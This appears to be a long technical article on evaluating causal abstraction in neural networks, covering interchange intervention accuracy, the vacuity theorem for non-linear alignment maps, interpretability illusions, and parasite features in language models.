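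2. Compare the two sets of changes using optimal transport, a mathematical method that finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. The result is a table of weights for how well each location matches each variable.
3. For each variable, choose how many of the best-matching locations to change and how strongly to change them. Pick the combination with the highest IIA on a second set of pairs.
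4. Measure IIA on a third set that played no part in the first three steps.

The method can start with whole layers and then narrow the search to parts of the best ones. Chang and colleagues tested it on hierarchical equality, on the carry variables of a small recurrent network that adds four-bit binary numbers, and on multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. On multiple choice, the version without a trained rotation came within 3.5 percentage points of a full DAS search. When they used the method to choose where DAS should search, accuracy stayed close to that of the full search, and the run took about a twentieth of the time on multiple choice and less than a third on binary addition.

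In these figures, IIA is a plain measure of quality, much like test accuracy in engineering. Chang and colleagues write that a high IIA supports a proposed match on the pairs they tested but doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction. Their typical intervention moves the activations at several locations part of the way towards the source values, or past them, instead of simply copying those values. With such a handle, as they call it, a researcher can make the network act as if the variable had changed. But the handle doesn't identify which activation stands for which value, which the theory of causal abstraction also requires.

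### What a low score leaves open

Partial credit is easiest to interpret when the score is close to 100%. A lower score can have several causes, and nearly all of them appear in the hierarchical equality results.

A low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong. Storing the first object scored 0.52 at layer 1 and not much higher at any other layer. The score may also be low because the site is wrong. The correct algorithm scored 1.00 at layer 1 but 0.50 at layer 3 of the same network, with the same kind of map. Or the map may be too weak to reach a variable that is there. With whole neurons, the correct algorithm scored 0.60 in one search and 0.73 in another, even at the correct layer. From the 0.60 alone, a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't compute equality.

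The search for a rotation can also fail. The high-level model with both relations scored 1.00 at layer 1, and part of that score comes from swapping left equality alone. The left-only model makes exactly the same predictions for those swaps, so the same rotation should score about as well on it. But the best of three searches for the left-only model reached only 0.90. If both scores come from the same network, as seems likely, gradient descent missed a rotation that would have scored about 1.00.

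A high score comes with an alignment that anyone can check on new pairs, whereas a low score means only that one search, in one place and with one kind of map, didn't find one. To conclude that the network does not use the algorithm, a researcher would have to rule out every other place and every other map.

In practice, researchers get around this by comparing scores that differ in only one factor. If one algorithm reaches 1.00 at a layer and another reaches 0.52 there with the same number of coordinates, the site and type of map clearly work for at least one algorithm, so the second algorithm is probably the problem. Feucht and colleagues vary the layer instead. The low score after layer 18 would mean little alone, but it follows a score above 95%, so the 80-point drop shows where the model stops relying on the starting month.

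A map that is too weak is the hardest of these problems to rule out, and the obvious remedy is a stronger map. Geiger and colleagues support using stronger maps. They worry that assuming linear representations is "too restrictive", and they cite small recurrent networks whose representations, nicknamed onions, no rotation can separate. Their theory therefore allows any invertible re-description of a network, and which ones are useful has to be tested experimentally. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

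## The case that unrestricted alignment maps make the score empty

Sutter and colleagues conclude from their proof that the definition of causal abstraction is empty without restrictions on the alignment map. If almost any network implements almost any algorithm, a researcher learns nothing about a particular network by finding that it implements a particular algorithm.

A researcher who allows stronger maps gets higher scores but can't tell how much of the rise comes from the network and how much from the map. Rotations may miss whatever a network stores non-linearly, so Sutter and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should simply go back to them. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

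### The theorem and its five conditions

The theorem covers any network and algorithm that together meet the five conditions listed below. For each such pair, every layer has an invertible map under which all matching interchange interventions give the same output in the network and in the algorithm, so IIA over all possible swaps is 100%. This includes swaps of several variables at once, and swaps whose copied values come from a run that already contained a swap.

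- The inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them one after another even if the list never ended. Sentences over a fixed vocabulary pass, and so do images, because each pixel takes one of finitely many colours. Lists of arbitrary real numbers fail.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations. For a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 when the weights are random.
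- Every output is within reach. For each layer and each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network rank that answer first. A language model may have words in its vocabulary that it can never rank first, but earlier research found that this seldom happens in practice.
- The algorithm fits into the network in the right order. Each variable needs a neuron of its own, a variable that depends on another needs a later one, and every layer must have a neuron to spare. A large network passes easily for any short algorithm.
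- The network solves the task, so it gives the algorithm's answer on every ordinary input.

None of these conditions concerns how the network reaches its answers. A network that adds three digits from left to right can meet them, and so can one that has memorised all 1,000 totals.

### How the proof builds the map

The construction is easiest to follow on the three-digit adder, where the hypothesis is that some layer holds *S*, the sum of the first two digits.

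1. Label each input by its digits, so that (1, 2, 3) gets the number 123. Let the map send the activations that the network produces on this input to the list (123, 123, …, 123), and treat the other 999 inputs in the same way. Each new coordinate now identifies the input by itself.
2. Assign the first coordinate to *S* and make a swap. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the result is (456, 123, …, 123). No ordinary input has this list, because an ordinary input's list repeats a single number.
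3. The list records both the base and the source, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer: 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Pick some activations from which the rest of the network outputs 12. The third condition guarantees that they exist. Let the inverse of the map send the list there.
4. Do the same for all 999,000 pairs in which base and source differ, and never use the same activations twice. There is always room, because a small enough change to the activations leaves the top answer as it was, so every answer has infinitely many settings to choose from.
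5. Define the map on all remaining activations in any way that keeps it invertible.

When an algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof goes through the network layer by layer and uses the spare neuron in each layer to carry forward a record of the earlier variables.

Ordinarily, we would conclude from a successful swap that the network outputs 12 because it computed 4 + 5 on the source and stored a 9 that its later layers could use. In this construction, the 12 comes from a table with 999,000 entries in the alignment map, and the later layers only output it. Filling in the table differently gives an algorithm that adds *y* and *z* first the same perfect score on the same network at the same layer.

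Sutter and colleagues themselves describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The map needs complete information about every activation and how the rest of the network responds to it, and a map built from a sample of inputs would have no entries for any other inputs. The theorem establishes that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent could find it from limited data.

The construction needs the fifth condition only for pairs in which base and source are the same input, because the swap then changes nothing and the score depends on the network's own answer. These are 1,000 of the million pairs, so a network that got every sum wrong but met the other four conditions could still score 99.9%.

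The proof treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but a computer typically stores each one in 32 bits or fewer. A single coordinate can then distinguish at most about four billion inputs, so the construction as it stands wouldn't work for every possible sentence. It could still work for any set of sentences that a researcher is likely to collect for an IIA test.

### Stronger maps on hierarchical equality

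To find out whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiments from the DAS paper with increasingly powerful maps. They trained a network with three hidden layers until it got over 99% of the problems right. They then ran the search for each type of map on 1,280,000 swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

Maps restricted to whole neurons generally did worst. Rotations reproduced the DAS paper's pattern of high scores early in the network and a sharp drop by the third layer, which suggests that the network computes the two equalities first and then combines them. With the reversible residual network (RevNet) as the map, IIA was close to perfect at all three layers, both for the algorithm with two equality variables and for the one with left equality only, so the score no longer indicated where the network computes the equalities.

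They then applied the search to an untrained network, whose weights were still random. The strongest map reached an IIA of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. As the network trained, weaker and weaker maps became sufficient. This seems the most useful finding in the experiment, because it suggests that training changes how complex a map has to be, not whether one exists.

A second task is a harsher test, because the correct answer is known. The input is six objects, and the output is True if the first two match and the middle two match, or if the middle two match and the last two match. The And-Or-And algorithm evaluates the two "and" clauses and joins them with "or". The And-Or algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then joins the two results with "and". Both give the right output on every input. Sutter and colleagues trained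 two networks, one to follow each algorithm, using the 2022 training method that raised the Boolean network's IIA to 100%. They then tested both algorithms on both networks.

| Algorithm the network was trained to follow | Algorithm tested | IIA with rotations, from layer 2 | IIA with a RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | about 0.75 | close to 1.00 |
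| And-Or | And-Or | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |

The score identified the right algorithm both times with rotations, but did not distinguish the algorithms with the RevNet. The RevNet maps came from ordinary training on a finite sample and did well on new pairs, so the problem isn't confined to the lookup table in the proof.

### Language models that fail the task

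The language-model experiments use indirect object identification. Each prompt introduces two people and then has one of them give something away, as in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation here is "Juana". The algorithm has one causal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

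Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They looked for the variable in the middle layer and let it occupy half of the layer's dimensions. Only the two larger models learn the task, but with a RevNet as the map, the algorithm aligned with models of all four sizes. For models with random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size.

The fully trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than the same models with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, these small models' activations concentrate in a few dominant directions, making the information the map needs harder to extract. Whatever the reason, a score that is lower for a trained network than for a random one can't be measuring how well the network has learned the algorithm.

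They followed the 410M model through its training, during which it starts to get the task right at around step 3,000.

- An eight-layer RevNet reached nearly perfect IIA at every step, including step 0.
- A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip around step 1,000.
- RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training.
- Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

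The last result looks like good evidence for rotations, and Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read it that way, but they say they can't turn the intuition into an argument. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task during its own training.

### Where the stronger maps failed

The theorem applies to any algorithm, so a strong enough map should also have matched the hierarchical equality network to the algorithm that only stores the first object, but IIA stayed near 50% with whole neurons, with rotations and with the RevNet.

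Sutter and colleagues first checked whether the network had thrown the first object away, which would break the second condition. They compared the activations for 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated the check ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations. They then tested the map. The RevNet scored no higher than 0.55 on its own training swaps when trained on the full set, but over 0.99 when trained on only 1,000. So it could memorise a thousand cases, but it was too small for the complicated function that the proof describes.

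The network's geometry probably explains why the function is so complicated. In the raw inputs, the closest two inputs that agree on both equality relations are about half as far apart as the closest two that don't. By the first hidden layer they are about 20 times closer, and by the third about 45 times closer. The network pushes together inputs that have the same relations, leaving only tiny differences that show which objects they contained. In principle a map could magnify those differences, but this one didn't learn to.

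This result weakens the claim that IIA with non-linear maps is worthless in practice, because IIA was low for the first-object algorithm, which the network very likely doesn't use. But the low score depended on the size of the map and the amount of data. A researcher who trained a RevNet on 1,000 swaps and reported IIA on those same swaps would have found almost perfect support for the wrong algorithm. The DAS paper also reported IIA on training data, but it used rotations and far more swaps, which is much safer.

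The result on random language models also has a weak point, because the perfect score apparently depended on names that the map had already seen in training. In the main experiment, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test set, but the same names did. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410M model with different names in the two sets, even complex maps failed to find an alignment on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation reasonably high.

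The searches could also fail unpredictably. Of five versions of the 410M model that started from different random weights, one never learned the task. Another learned it, but the search found no working map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor training of the map. The loss sometimes stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly, so a researcher who stopped early would have reported a low score even though the search would soon have found an alignment.

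### The older dispute about probes

Researchers have had a similar argument before about probes, which read a quantity, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A linear probe can extract only what the activations already represent fairly explicitly, but a large neural network used as a probe can extract almost anything the input contained, because it can do the computation itself. High accuracy from such a probe is therefore only weak evidence that the network under study had computed parts of speech.

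Interventions also test whether the rest of the network uses what the researcher has found. Sutter and colleagues argue that, if the alignment map is powerful enough, this test can succeed even when the network never used the variable. The map reads the activations, and its inverse writes new ones. A powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's answer and write whatever activations make the network give that answer. The test then succeeds because the later layers use these new activations.

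Probing researchers tried several remedies. Some reported a probe's complexity alongside its accuracy, so that readers could see how much complexity each gain in accuracy required. Others measured how concisely a probe could describe the labels, and some looked for probes that need no labels at all. The best-known remedy is the control task, proposed by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019, in which the probe is also trained on a task of the same form with arbitrary labels. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right has memorised them. A good probe should therefore do well on the real task but badly on the control.

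As Sutter and colleagues note, Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts applied this remedy to causal abstraction in *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark that compares intervention methods on linguistic tasks. The equivalent for an alignment map is to train a second map of the same kind on the same base–source pairs, with the algorithm's answers replaced by arbitrary ones, and compare the two scores. The gap between them would be informative for a rotation, where the second score would ideally stay near chance, but not for an unrestricted map, where both scores would be 100% for every network.

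Control tasks can detect memorising, but they are much worse at detecting a map that computes the answer. The inputs to the random hierarchical equality network were random vectors of real numbers, so the test inputs were almost certainly all new to the map. The map still scored over 80%, so it must have learned something general about equality. On arbitrary labels, the same map would do no better than guessing on new inputs, so it would pass the control even though it had found an algorithm in a network with random weights.

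A more direct check for that case is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. Similar checks in the DAS paper and in *CausalGym* sometimes gave scores above chance. The check takes little extra effort, but subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's wouldn't give a clean measure. For the 31M and 70M Pythia models, the difference would be negative.

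### Requiring maps to generalise

Another reply, based on the test with new names, is to accept an alignment only if its map still works on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Sutter and colleagues endorse this requirement themselves and think generalisation should have a central role in causal abstraction analysis. It rules out the lookup table, since a table made for one set of names has no entries for another. The test with new names also distinguished the random language model from the trained one, which ordinary test data had not done.

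How much the requirement achieves depends on how the test inputs must differ from those used to fit the map. Random networks have passed tests on inputs that were new in the usual sense. Random language models passed on unseen sentences, though not on unseen names, and the random equality network passed even on unseen objects. A stricter test might draw the objects from a different range of values or change how often pairs match, but a researcher would have to know beforehand which change would expose the map.

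The evidence for generalisation also comes from one model size, one layer and one algorithm. A map fitted to the random network didn't transfer to new names, while one fitted to the trained network did. This doesn't establish whether a map for a wrong algorithm would also transfer on the trained network. It might, since a RevNet matched both algorithms on new pairs in the And-Or experiment.

### Restricting which maps count

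The most common reply is that the theorem is correct but doesn't apply to the claims researchers actually make. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) builds a restriction on the maps into the definition of implementation. In that paper, a system implements an algorithm, relative to a class of admissible re-descriptions, if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after one of those re-descriptions. If the class contains every invertible map, the theorem shows that claims of implementation are nearly worthless, but it doesn't show this if the class contains only rotations.

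Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if a computation is just a sequence of states, and any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, then even very simple objects implement any computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also preserve causal structure, so the parts of the system must affect each other as the parts of the computation do. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that this requirement, which many people thought solved the problem, doesn't solve it if the map can redefine the parts, because an unrestricted map can pass every interchange intervention, and these interventions test causal structure directly.

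Geiger and colleagues give a small circuit that shows the trouble without any training. It takes four binary inputs and has two intermediate variables. The first, *D*₁, is True if the first two inputs are equal. The second, *D*₂, is already the answer to the whole hierarchical equality problem. The output copies *D*₂, and *D*₁ affects nothing.

We can keep *D*₁ and replace *D*₂ with a new variable that is True when *D*₁ and *D*₂ agree. This change is invertible, and the new variable always records whether the last two inputs are equal. In these variables, the circuit computes left and right equality and compares them, which is the standard algorithm.

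In a base whose first two inputs are equal and whose last two are not, *D*₁ is True, *D*₂ is False and the new variable is False. Copying the left equality from a source whose first two inputs differ changes the new description to (False, False), and translating back makes *D*₂ True. The circuit then outputs True, as the algorithm predicts. The outputs also match for every other pair of base and source, so IIA is 100% even though the circuit never uses *D*₁. The translation back to the original variables performs the comparison that the algorithm attributes to the circuit.

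A rotation can't do this. Write True as +1 and False as −1, and take a base and a source that both have *D*₂ = +1 but opposite values of *D*₁. The algorithm requires the swap to lower the output to −1, but swapping along any one direction in the plane of *D*₁ and *D*₂ can lower *D*₂ no further than 0.

Geiger and colleagues don't think it is obvious whether this circuit should count as implementing the algorithm. Setting left equality in the new description is a strange intervention in the old one. Setting it to True, for example, means fixing *D*₁ at True and also replacing the rule for *D*₂ so that it depends only on the last two inputs. They allow that the circuit represents left equality indirectly, since this operation has the right effects. They also suggest that one might count only operations on parts of the system that plausibly carry meaning.

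Three criteria for what carries meaning come from earlier work by Harding. A part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the part can sometimes get the property wrong. These criteria give a reason to restrict alignment maps that doesn't depend on the theorem. Under the lookup-table map, each coordinate carries plenty of information, but the network doesn't use it in the way the algorithm specifies, because the table supplies the answer.

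The third criterion raises a different problem. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that follows an algorithm almost perfectly but treats one unequal pair as equal. The network implements a second algorithm that treats that pair as equal, and by that algorithm it makes no error. We can say the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the simpler first algorithm, which fits slightly less well. With unrestricted maps, both algorithms fit perfectly, so fit can't justify that preference.

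For language models, the argument for admitting linear maps in particular is mostly empirical. Researchers have found linear representations of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and other tasks, and Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody knew of a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Information that a linear function can extract is also easy for the next layer to use, since most layers begin by taking weighted sums. But small recurrent networks provide counterexamples. One team also reported that a model trained on the board game Othello represents the board non-linearly, though later work disputed this.

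This reply assumes something that researchers would like to find out. Sutter and colleagues point out that causal abstraction would be a good way to test whether networks store information linearly, but not if the method allows only linear maps. They advise researchers to use linear maps if they have reason to think the features they want are linear, and otherwise to accept some trade-off between accuracy and complexity. This advice is sensible, but using linear maps on that basis makes linearity an assumption, and a high IIA can be no more convincing than that assumption.

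### Blocks that don't mix

A proof that training recovers a network's variables up to harmless changes would give a less arbitrary way to choose the admissible maps. Identifiability theory studies when such recovery is possible. A learned representation is identifiable if all models trained on the same data under the same assumptions recover the same underlying factors. Some results prove recovery only for groups of coordinates, called blocks, rather than for single coordinates. Two trained models may then order the blocks differently and represent the information within a block differently, but they group the same information together.

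In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger consider the case where each block stands for one causal variable. They prove that a re-description preserves every constructive causal abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it applies an invertible function within each block and then moves coordinates to new positions, with the record of which coordinates belong to which variable updated to match.

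The counterexample uses two binary variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each in its own block. The re-description keeps *x*₂ and replaces *x*₁ with a variable that is 1 when *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ. Setting *x*₁ to 0 then means copying the current value of *x*₂ into the new variable, so an intervention that used to set a constant now depends on the state of the system. Neither new variable determines *x*₁ on its own. Apart from a relabelling of values, this is the same re-description that made the idle variable in Geiger and colleagues' circuit look useful.

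Unlike the linear restriction, the theorem allows a map to be arbitrarily non-linear within each block but not to mix blocks. This excludes many rotations, which mix coordinates across a whole layer, and the lookup table, which spreads the identity of the input over every coordinate. A map that mixes blocks can still happen to preserve a particular abstraction. Zaghw and colleagues give an example in which a value that leaks from one block into another cancels out. Their guarantee covers all abstractions on the given blocks, so it excludes some maps that would be harmless for a specific abstraction.

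They illustrate the result with eleven small autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. The data are synthetic, with two pairs of hidden factors, and each autoencoder has two blocks of two coordinates. One autoencoder serves as the reference, and four of the other ten reconstructed the data well enough to keep. When an edit to a block in the reference model was translated into the corresponding block of each of these four, it changed the intended factor and left the others nearly unchanged. The normalised error was at most 0.012, against about 0.007 for the same edits in the reference model. The other six were dropped before any edits, so the experiment doesn't cover models that learned the data badly.

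This doesn't yet protect IIA from the vacuity theorem, because Zaghw and colleagues assume that the blocks are known and that an exact abstraction on them already exists. They name recovering both as the main open problem. A researcher using DAS has a trained network but no known blocks, and searches for a map that will produce them. If someone proved that the blocks in a language model's layers are identifiable, the proof would determine the admissible maps before anyone computed a score, and a high IIA could no longer come from a map that mixes blocks. Until then, researchers have to choose the class of maps themselves, and most choose rotations.

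## Whether linear alignment maps are a sufficient restriction

A rotation can't contain a lookup table, so the vacuity theorem for unrestricted maps doesn't apply to it. But a rotation can combine two directions that are unrelated inside the network, and a swap along the combined direction can change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often this happens and whether it is a flaw in the method or a property of networks.

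### A direction with no effect joined to one that is always zero

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that takes one number, computes three hidden neurons and outputs one number:

$$
h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 .
$$

The output always equals the input, and only $h_3$ carries the signal. $h_1$ also stores *x*, but it has no weight in the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call $h_2$ dormant because it is 0 on every input but would change the output if set to another value.

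Suppose we hypothesize that the hidden layer stores *x*. With *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 5 as the source, a successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5. Swapping $h_3$ does this, but swapping $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1, because $h_1$ has no weight and $h_2$ is 0 in both runs.

A swap along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ also succeeds. In the plane of these two neurons, the base is at (1, 0) and the source is at (5, 0). Their difference, (4, 0), projects onto the diagonal as (2, 2), so the swap moves the base to (3, 2). $h_3$ is still 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so the diagonal has an IIA of 100% even though it leaves out $h_3$, the only neuron that carries the signal.

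The diagonal works because $h_1$ differs between the inputs and $h_2$ affects the output. If we swap both neurons, we get (5, 0) and the output stays at 1, so replacing the whole layer has less effect than replacing only the diagonal direction. Swapping along a direction at an angle θ to $h_1$ changes $h_2$ by 4 sin θ cos θ. This change is largest at 45 degrees, where it is half the difference in $h_1$ between the inputs.

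Language models can have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, each feed-forward block expands its input to 3,072 neurons and then compresses the result to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an illusory direction on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Earlier manual analysis had found that in GPT-2 small, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this record. The feed-forward block of layer 8 seemed to play almost no part. The researchers used DAS to search for a single direction in that block, and again in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each swap was between prompts with the names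 in opposite order, so a successful swap makes the model give the wrong name.

They measured how often the answer flipped, which is the IIA on these pairs, and how far the swap closed the gap between the model's scores for the two names. At 100% on the second measure the gap is gone, and above that the model on average scores the wrong name higher.

| What the swap replaces | Share of the gap closed | Answers flipped |
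|---|---|---|
| All activations in the feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the later name heads don't use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

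The feed-forward block behaves like the toy network. Swapping a single direction has a sizeable effect, but swapping the whole block has none, and most of the direction's effect disappears when the part that can't influence the output is removed. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the block's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, the effect survives removing the part that can't influence the output. Makelov and colleagues think directions there are less prone to the problem because everything that passes from earlier to later layers at that word goes through the residual stream, so no route bypasses the swap.

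### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several of the inventors of DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions will be common in feed-forward blocks. A network's inputs vary along some surface in the space of activations, and that surface need not be perpendicular to the directions without effect. They reject the word "illusion" because they consider the directions real facts about the network's geometry that an interpretability method ought to find.

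In their main argument, Wu and colleagues apply the test in the table to $h_3$, the direction in the toy network that everyone considers genuine. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the effective part of the $h_3$ direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2). The remainder, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect. Swapping along (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction also counts as an illusion by this test.

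The swap gives 1.8 because the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than one unit, and a short vector produces a small change. Makelov and colleagues define swaps along directions of unit length, and after rescaling the swap gives exactly 5, because the output depends on the activations only along that direction. Rescaling therefore improves the result, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would worsen it. But neither version of the test separates the genuine direction from the illusory one in this network, because the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives 5 with rescaling too, and 2.6 without it.

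Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in the toy network are artificial. If we rotate its hidden layer, the diagonal takes the role of $h_3$, and one of the other two directions becomes disconnected and the other dormant. They add that in a real model, the corresponding change of coordinates would have to mix different components, such as a feed-forward block and the residual stream.

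The reply also disputes the evidence from language models. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and Wu and colleagues read a 4.2% IIA as a failure to find anything. They also distrust the gap measure. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, the measure records a drop of about 50%, though the model's answer hasn't changed. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

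In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues used a learned direction to change a fact that a larger GPT-2 model recalled. This is weaker evidence because they trained each direction on one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and many directions could do that.

IIA did fairly well in the name experiment. It was 4.2% where the earlier analysis had found almost nothing and 74.8% where that analysis had found the signal. To show that IIA with linear maps is misleading in real language models, critics needed a case in which the wrong direction scores high.

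### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give such a case in *Parasite Features*. Several of them had also worked on the vacuity theorem. Their account requires two kinds of direction in a layer's activations.

- Along a discriminative direction, the inputs fall into two separate groups according to some property, such as the gender of a sentence's subject.
- A push along a steering direction changes the output in a predictable way, for example from a singular verb to a plural one.

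A parasite feature is a direction, found by an alignment map, that combines a discriminative direction with a steering direction, although the two are causally unrelated in the network. Swapping values along the parasite feature measures the property along the discriminative direction and shifts the activations along the steering direction.

Their thought experiment starts with a competent English language model. It continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", because verbs agree with the subject's number, not its gender. We add one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model's outputs stay the same. Nothing in the model connects gender to the verb, so no alignment should support an algorithm that gives feminine subjects plural verbs.

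But an alignment map can use a direction at 45 degrees between the new neuron and the direction that controls verb number. Swapping the value along this direction from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence then pushes the model towards "are". This construction doesn't require adding a neuron to real models, since they already record the subject's gender for other purposes, such as choosing between "he" and "she".

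Sutter and colleagues call the earlier illusions a special case of parasite features, because a parasite feature's steering direction doesn't have to be dormant, and its discriminative direction can have effects elsewhere in the model. In this example, the model uses the steering direction whenever the subject is plural.

### What a linear map needs, and what a rotation needs

When an invertible linear map swaps a single coordinate, the result always has the form

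$$
h' = h_b + \langle r,\; h_s - h_b \rangle \, w .
$$

Here *r* is the direction along which the swap compares source and base, and *w* is the direction along which it moves the base. An invertible linear map can have any *r* and *w* whose inner product is 1. If *d* is a discriminative direction, *s* a steering direction, and the two are perpendicular, we can choose *r* = *d* and *w* = *d* + λ*s*, with λ as large as we like. The swap then gives the base the source's value along *d* and also moves it along *s* by λ times the difference between the source's and base's values along *d*.

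λ has to be large enough that a swap between the two groups changes the output, and small enough that a swap within one group doesn't. Suppose masculine subjects lie between −1.1 and −0.9 on the gender coordinate, and feminine subjects between 0.9 and 1.1. All the subjects are singular and sit at −2 on the number coordinate. The model writes "is" below −1 and "are" above +1.

A swap from feminine to masculine must move the number coordinate from −2 past +1, a change of more than 3. The smallest gender difference is 1.8, so λ must exceed 3/1.8, or about 1.67. Two subjects of the same gender differ by at most 0.2, and swapping them must move the number coordinate by less than 1, so λ must stay below 5. Any value between these limits works. With λ = 2, a swap from "woman" into "man" moves the number coordinate to between 1.6 and 2.4, and the model writes "are".

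The theorem requires the lower limit on λ to be below the upper one:

$$
\frac{M + T}{2D} < \frac{G}{U} .
$$

On the number coordinate, *M* = 2 is the largest distance of any input from zero, *T* = 1 is the steering threshold, and *G* = 1 is the distance from the inputs to the nearest threshold. On the gender coordinate, *D* = 0.9 is how far each group stays from zero, and *U* = 0.2 is the spread within one group. With these values, the condition is 1.67 < 5. Sutter and colleagues conclude that when the condition holds, some invertible linear map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network.

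The theorem also needs an unlisted condition, that the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, because no map can change the output when base and source are the same. An English model fails this condition for the gender-to-verb algorithm. It writes "is" after a feminine subject, and a swap between two feminine subjects still gives "is", but the algorithm predicts "are". If half the subjects are feminine, IIA with this map would be 75%, not 100%. The condition does hold for an algorithm that gets the right answers in the wrong way, which is the more worrying case.

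A rotation has much less freedom, because *r* and *w* must be the same unit vector. It can't amplify anything, and the toy network's limit of one half applies. In the example, the largest gender difference is 2.2, so a rotation can move the number coordinate by at most 1.1, from −2 to −0.9, which is not enough to produce "are".

Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. Each group's distance from zero must exceed *M* + *T*, so the genders would have to lie beyond ±3 instead of ±0.9. The variation within a group, summed over both directions, must also stay below 2*G*. A rotation is therefore at risk where the inputs differ a lot along one direction and a small push along another changes the output.

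Linear maps rule out many wrong algorithms. In a linear swap, the vector added to the base's activation depends only on the difference between the source and base activations. In hierarchical equality, changing "the first two are equal" from True to False should make the answer False for some bases and True for others. Adding the same vector can't do both, so a linear map can't make an idle equality variable appear to control the answer this way.

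### Verb agreement and the carry digit

Sutter and colleagues tested their idea with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole layer, then applies an invertible 2-by-2 linear map to the first two coordinates. The swap replaces the first of these coordinates. This map is flexible enough for the direction the swap compares to differ from the direction in which it moves the base. They could also plot the result because only two coordinates were involved.

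The agreement experiment used Pythia-1b, a small open language model, and the nonsensical rule from the thought experiment. The training set had 400 pairs of sentences, and the test set had another 50. The outcome measure was the change in the log ratio of singular to plural verb probabilities, because many continuations are grammatical. With the more flexible map, gender strongly controlled the verb across layers. Rotations had a weaker effect.

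Two other models complicate the comparison between the maps. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer scored 2.83 with the flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT2-medium, the flexible map scored 2.46 and the rotation 2.53. A score of 2.5 corresponds to roughly a twelvefold change in relative probability. Sutter and colleagues don't settle why the maps did about equally well in GPT2-medium. One explanation they mention is that rotations find parasites there too. It is hard to see what else a rotation could find that makes gender control verb number.

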